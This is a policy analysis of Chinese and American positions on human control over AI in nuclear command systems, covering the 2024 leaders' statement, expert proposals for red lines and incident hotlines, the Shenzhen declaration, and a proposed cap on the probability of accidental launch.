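Critics think Beijing stays out because it wants freedom to develop military AI. That motive is compatible with the official reasons, since a government that insists on a UN agreement faces no new limits until one exists. China told the UN in 2024 that banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons would require a legal instrument, while "acceptable" ones would need only measures to reduce their risks. The effect of this approach would depend largely on which weapons China counted as unacceptable.

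India has also declined to endorse the REAIM declarations, so China's refusals aren't evidence of a uniquely Chinese plan. China did accept a limit on nuclear decisions with the American president. If China is protecting its freedom of action, it is probably doing so mainly for drones, targeting software and other conventional systems. These can still affect a nuclear crisis, for example if they hit a command post that nuclear and conventional forces share.

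### What Chinese experts agree on

Chinese specialists disagree about whether AI will make nuclear war more likely, but hardly any propose letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. Saalman finds that Chinese academic papers cite the importance of human control over nuclear decisions. The writers who argued against automated retaliation in 2021, and against trusting AI with nuclear decisions in 2022, were also defending human control.

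China gives up little by agreeing to this. Software that could launch missiles on its own would take away the authority that the Central Military Commission guards most closely. Because China has a no-first-use policy, it also gains less from automatic retaliation than a country that plans to fire within minutes. The consensus is therefore credible, but it settles only the easiest question, which is whether software should be able to launch missiles on its own.

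In another chapter of the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao calls the 2024 statement a clear red line but considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic. Sun wants both governments to weigh the benefits of AI as well, and proposes breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, then identifying the risks and agreeing on red lines at each step.

Qi's reason for going step by step is that AI will be embedded at many points in systems that combine people and machines, rather than simply taking over "the button". Qi considers this the most complex problem for both countries and argues that governments have to manage the whole system. Yuan likewise treats the degree of human control as one of three factors that could influence nuclear use. On this view, human control is a matter of degree, and a promise about one decision cannot show how much of it a system has.

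### From sensor to launch

RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, also distinguishes the decision that the 2024 statement covers from the use of AI elsewhere in NC3. The table shows how the statement, read literally, applies to each step.

| Step | What AI could do | Does the 2024 statement rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Label a heat signal as a missile | No |
| Assessing the attack | Estimate its size, origin and targets | No |
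| Informing leaders | Summarise reports and leave some out | No |
| Raising the alert | Order units to a higher level of readiness | No |
| Preparing options | Draft responses and rank them | No |
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Take the decision without a person | Yes |
| Choosing targets after that decision | Assign warheads to targets | Unclear |
| Sending the order | Choose its route and check that it is genuine | No |
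| Launching | Fire when a genuine order arrives | Probably not |

Some of these permissions are harmless. Letting software route an order through an undamaged cable, for example, does not change the order. Letting it raise the alert level is more dangerous, because an American president might respond by raising readiness too, or by attacking. A machine could therefore start a nuclear confrontation without either country breaking its commitments, although in practice the Central Military Commission reserves the decision to raise the alert for itself.

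The choice of targets is a harder case. A leader might decide to retaliate but let software choose whether the missiles hit remote silos or bases next to cities. The decision to use nuclear weapons arguably includes the choice of targets, but the statement is too short to settle the question.

It also leaves open when the person has to decide. Suppose Chinese leaders feared that an American strike would kill them. They might program a computer to retaliate if it detected nuclear explosions in China and lost contact with Beijing. A person would have made the decision, perhaps days earlier, but a computer would detect whether the conditions for retaliation had been met. Beijing could call this human control, though Washington could reasonably disagree.

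The United States made a more demanding commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers at least some of the warning and advice, and "executing" covers the launch. None of the Chinese documents in Saalman's survey contains a commitment that broad. But the Trump administration had not issued its own review when Saalman wrote in February 2026, and it puts competitiveness ahead of regulation in its AI policy.

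Readers sometimes interpret the joint statement this broadly. Shanahan cites it as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of a launch, but the leaders mentioned only the decision. Scharre and Depp, who argued in 2024 that nuclear powers should make such a commitment, are more cautious, calling China's a valuable first step that leaves much work to do.

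### What would count as control?

Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that the Chinese side of the unofficial dialogue with the United States had begun to define "meaningful human control", a term the Americans did not use. As of October 2025 the two sides had not finalised a joint glossary, despite their efforts. By June 2026 the Brookings and Tsinghua group had met 14 times, and each side had published three reports on AI terms.

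The American term comes from a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise judgment in advance, by deciding that a weapon is suitable for a mission and then letting it find its own targets. The term "control" suggests that someone can still intervene afterwards. China asked for this in 2021, when it said people should be able to suspend a weapon at any time. That standard suits a drone better than a ballistic missile, which its crew cannot call back after launch.

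For nuclear weapons, the more serious problem arises before the launch. If software has selected the evidence, estimated the chance of an attack and ranked the responses, a leader who approves the first option has made the decision in name only. The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 shows how this can happen. Biddle says that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to generate the report. People supervised the work throughout, so a rule requiring human involvement would not have stopped the military from planning to intercept the ship.

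The danger this objection describes is real, but the objection goes too far if it means that nobody who relies on a machine is in control. Leaders have always depended on officers to decide which radar data to pass on, and those officers can be wrong, biased or afraid of their superiors. But a leader can ask two officers separately why they believe an attack is under way, and may notice if they disagree. If the same model is behind every report, the second answer adds no independent evidence, and automation bias makes it less likely that anyone will ask.

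Governments could measure how much control a person has by running exercises with both real and false warnings. Suppose leaders in training see 100 warnings of each kind. A leader who approves 95 of the real ones and ten of the false ones is telling them apart. If another approves 95 of each, the outcome would be almost the same with nobody there, yet both leaders are "in the loop". A definition of human control based on such results would be much harder to satisfy by just having a person sign off, though an exercise cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack.

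The results would also depend heavily on China's nuclear posture, because under launch on warning a leader must decide before any explosion can confirm the software's warning. China's move towards an early warning counterstrike could therefore weaken human control more than any particular AI system would, even if China's official position stayed the same.

### The Jiang and Sisson proposals

Jiang Tianjiao and Melanie Sisson, who both take part in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, published proposals in September 2026 that would fill some of these gaps. The Straits Times reports that Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. In an earlier policy brief, Jiang wrote that more research on actual military AI was needed to establish what such control looks like in practice.

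Jiang also proposes two red lines for AI. It should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons, which largely restates the 2024 principle, or autonomously attack nuclear command systems, which is new. Jiang would add protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Sisson proposes that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure.

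Their proposals would reduce the risk that a malfunctioning or hijacked AI agent starts a crisis. But as The Straits Times describes them, neither forbids human-ordered attacks on nuclear command, which Chinese strategists fear most. A country under attack also could not tell whether a person had authorised it. The rules would be useful mainly because they would require each government to design its cyber weapons so that they cannot start such an attack by themselves. That is in each government's interest even if the other side cheats, because it would suffer the retaliation if its own weapons started an attack.

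A rule against any cyberattack on nuclear command would address the Chinese fear more directly, but it would be harder to agree on. Chinese nuclear and conventional forces may share some systems, so Washington would worry that the rule would put much of China's conventional command network off limits in a war. Beijing could make the rule easier to accept by separating its nuclear and conventional networks.

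Jiang's hotline for military AI incidents could face the same delays that Freeman expects on the existing hotline. In a January 2026 article that The Straits Times cites, Freeman wrote that China's rigid hierarchy discourages junior officers from taking the initiative with American counterparts.

Qi's version of the idea could partly get around this. Qi suggests using the channel only to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, local, spoofed or spreading, and leaving blame for later. Officers would exchange a short standard message giving the time, the sector affected, how confident they were about who was responsible, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain the incident. Senior leaders could approve the format in advance, so a duty officer would only have to fill it in. The leaders might still be reluctant to let a junior officer admit to Washington that a Chinese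 system had failed.

Neither the Chinese nor the US government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry is the obvious office to handle them, since it is responsible for both AI and nuclear weapons. In Washington, several agencies share that responsibility.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Experts had hoped for official progress in 2026. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but no discussions had followed by early May 2026. Later that month, the two leaders met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

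On 19 November 2026 Xi hosted Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Its four points concern UN reform, petroleum supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. On nuclear war, the leaders reaffirmed that it "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

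It is less certain what Trump and Xi themselves agreed. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*.

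These descriptions come from the American side. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, a Chinese account of the meeting with Putin, reports that Xi called for open communication channels and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, but includes nothing from him on AI. This doesn't contradict Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, because he was describing what Xi agreed with Trump. But it leaves a few spoken sentences from Bessent as the most detailed version of that agreement.

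If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement covers far more than the 2024 statement, because it applies to major conventional operations as well as nuclear strikes. But it requires less, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Giving an officer ten seconds to confirm a machine's recommendation would satisfy Bessent's wording. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They still have to decide which operations count as major, and they probably would not include a cyberattack on a command network or an order to raise the nuclear alert.

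Verification may be the hardest part. Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told WFTV that neither country has much incentive to restrict its capabilities unless it believes its competitor will do the same. In the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, the political scientist Sheena Greitens asks whether promises to keep people in nuclear decisions are credible or merely tactical, given how hard it is to verify any use of AI in nuclear command. The promise not to let a machine decide is believable without inspections, because leaders have their own reasons to keep that power. A promise to limit AI in warning or planning would be much less believable, because a government could gain minutes by breaking it without outsiders noticing.

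The Shenzhen declaration was also a missed opportunity to bring in a third nuclear power. In June, Sun had suggested that China and the United States persuade Russia, Britain and France to adopt the 2024 principle and then take it to the UN. With Putin present, the three leaders could have repeated the principle in a single sentence. Officials can still raise it in the nuclear dialogue they promised or in the talks on AI. CNAS had urged Trump to have working-level experts discuss AI in nuclear operations, since they would be better placed than presidents to go through the steps one at a time.

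### A limit on accidental launches

In War on the Rocks, Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan propose a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch for the whole command system, so a government would not have to define human control at every step.

The limit each state sets on the risk of accidental launch matters. If each of the world's nine nuclear-armed states accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one accidental launch in 50 years would be more than 4%. If each accepted a risk of 1 in a million, the chance would be about 0.045%.

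No government could show from experience that it met either standard. China has had nuclear weapons for 62 years. If the annual risk had been constant, 62 years without an accidental launch would show, with 95% confidence, only that it was below about 5%. To show with the same confidence that the risk was below 1 in 10,000, China would need about 30,000 years without an accidental launch. Engineers would therefore have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts and people, and those rates are least certain for new AI systems in a crisis.

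The limit would also have to cover launches that a leader orders because of a false warning. If engineers counted only unauthorised or technical launches, a system could meet the limit while regularly misleading the leader, which is the failure human control is supposed to prevent.

If applied properly, the method would draw attention to choices that have little to do with AI. Mounting warheads on missiles in peacetime and planning to launch on warning would probably raise the risk far more than a new classifier could, so Chinese planners would have to justify that posture before debating the software. They could adopt a numerical limit on the risk without a treaty and without publishing the figure, but a secret limit would not reassure Washington.
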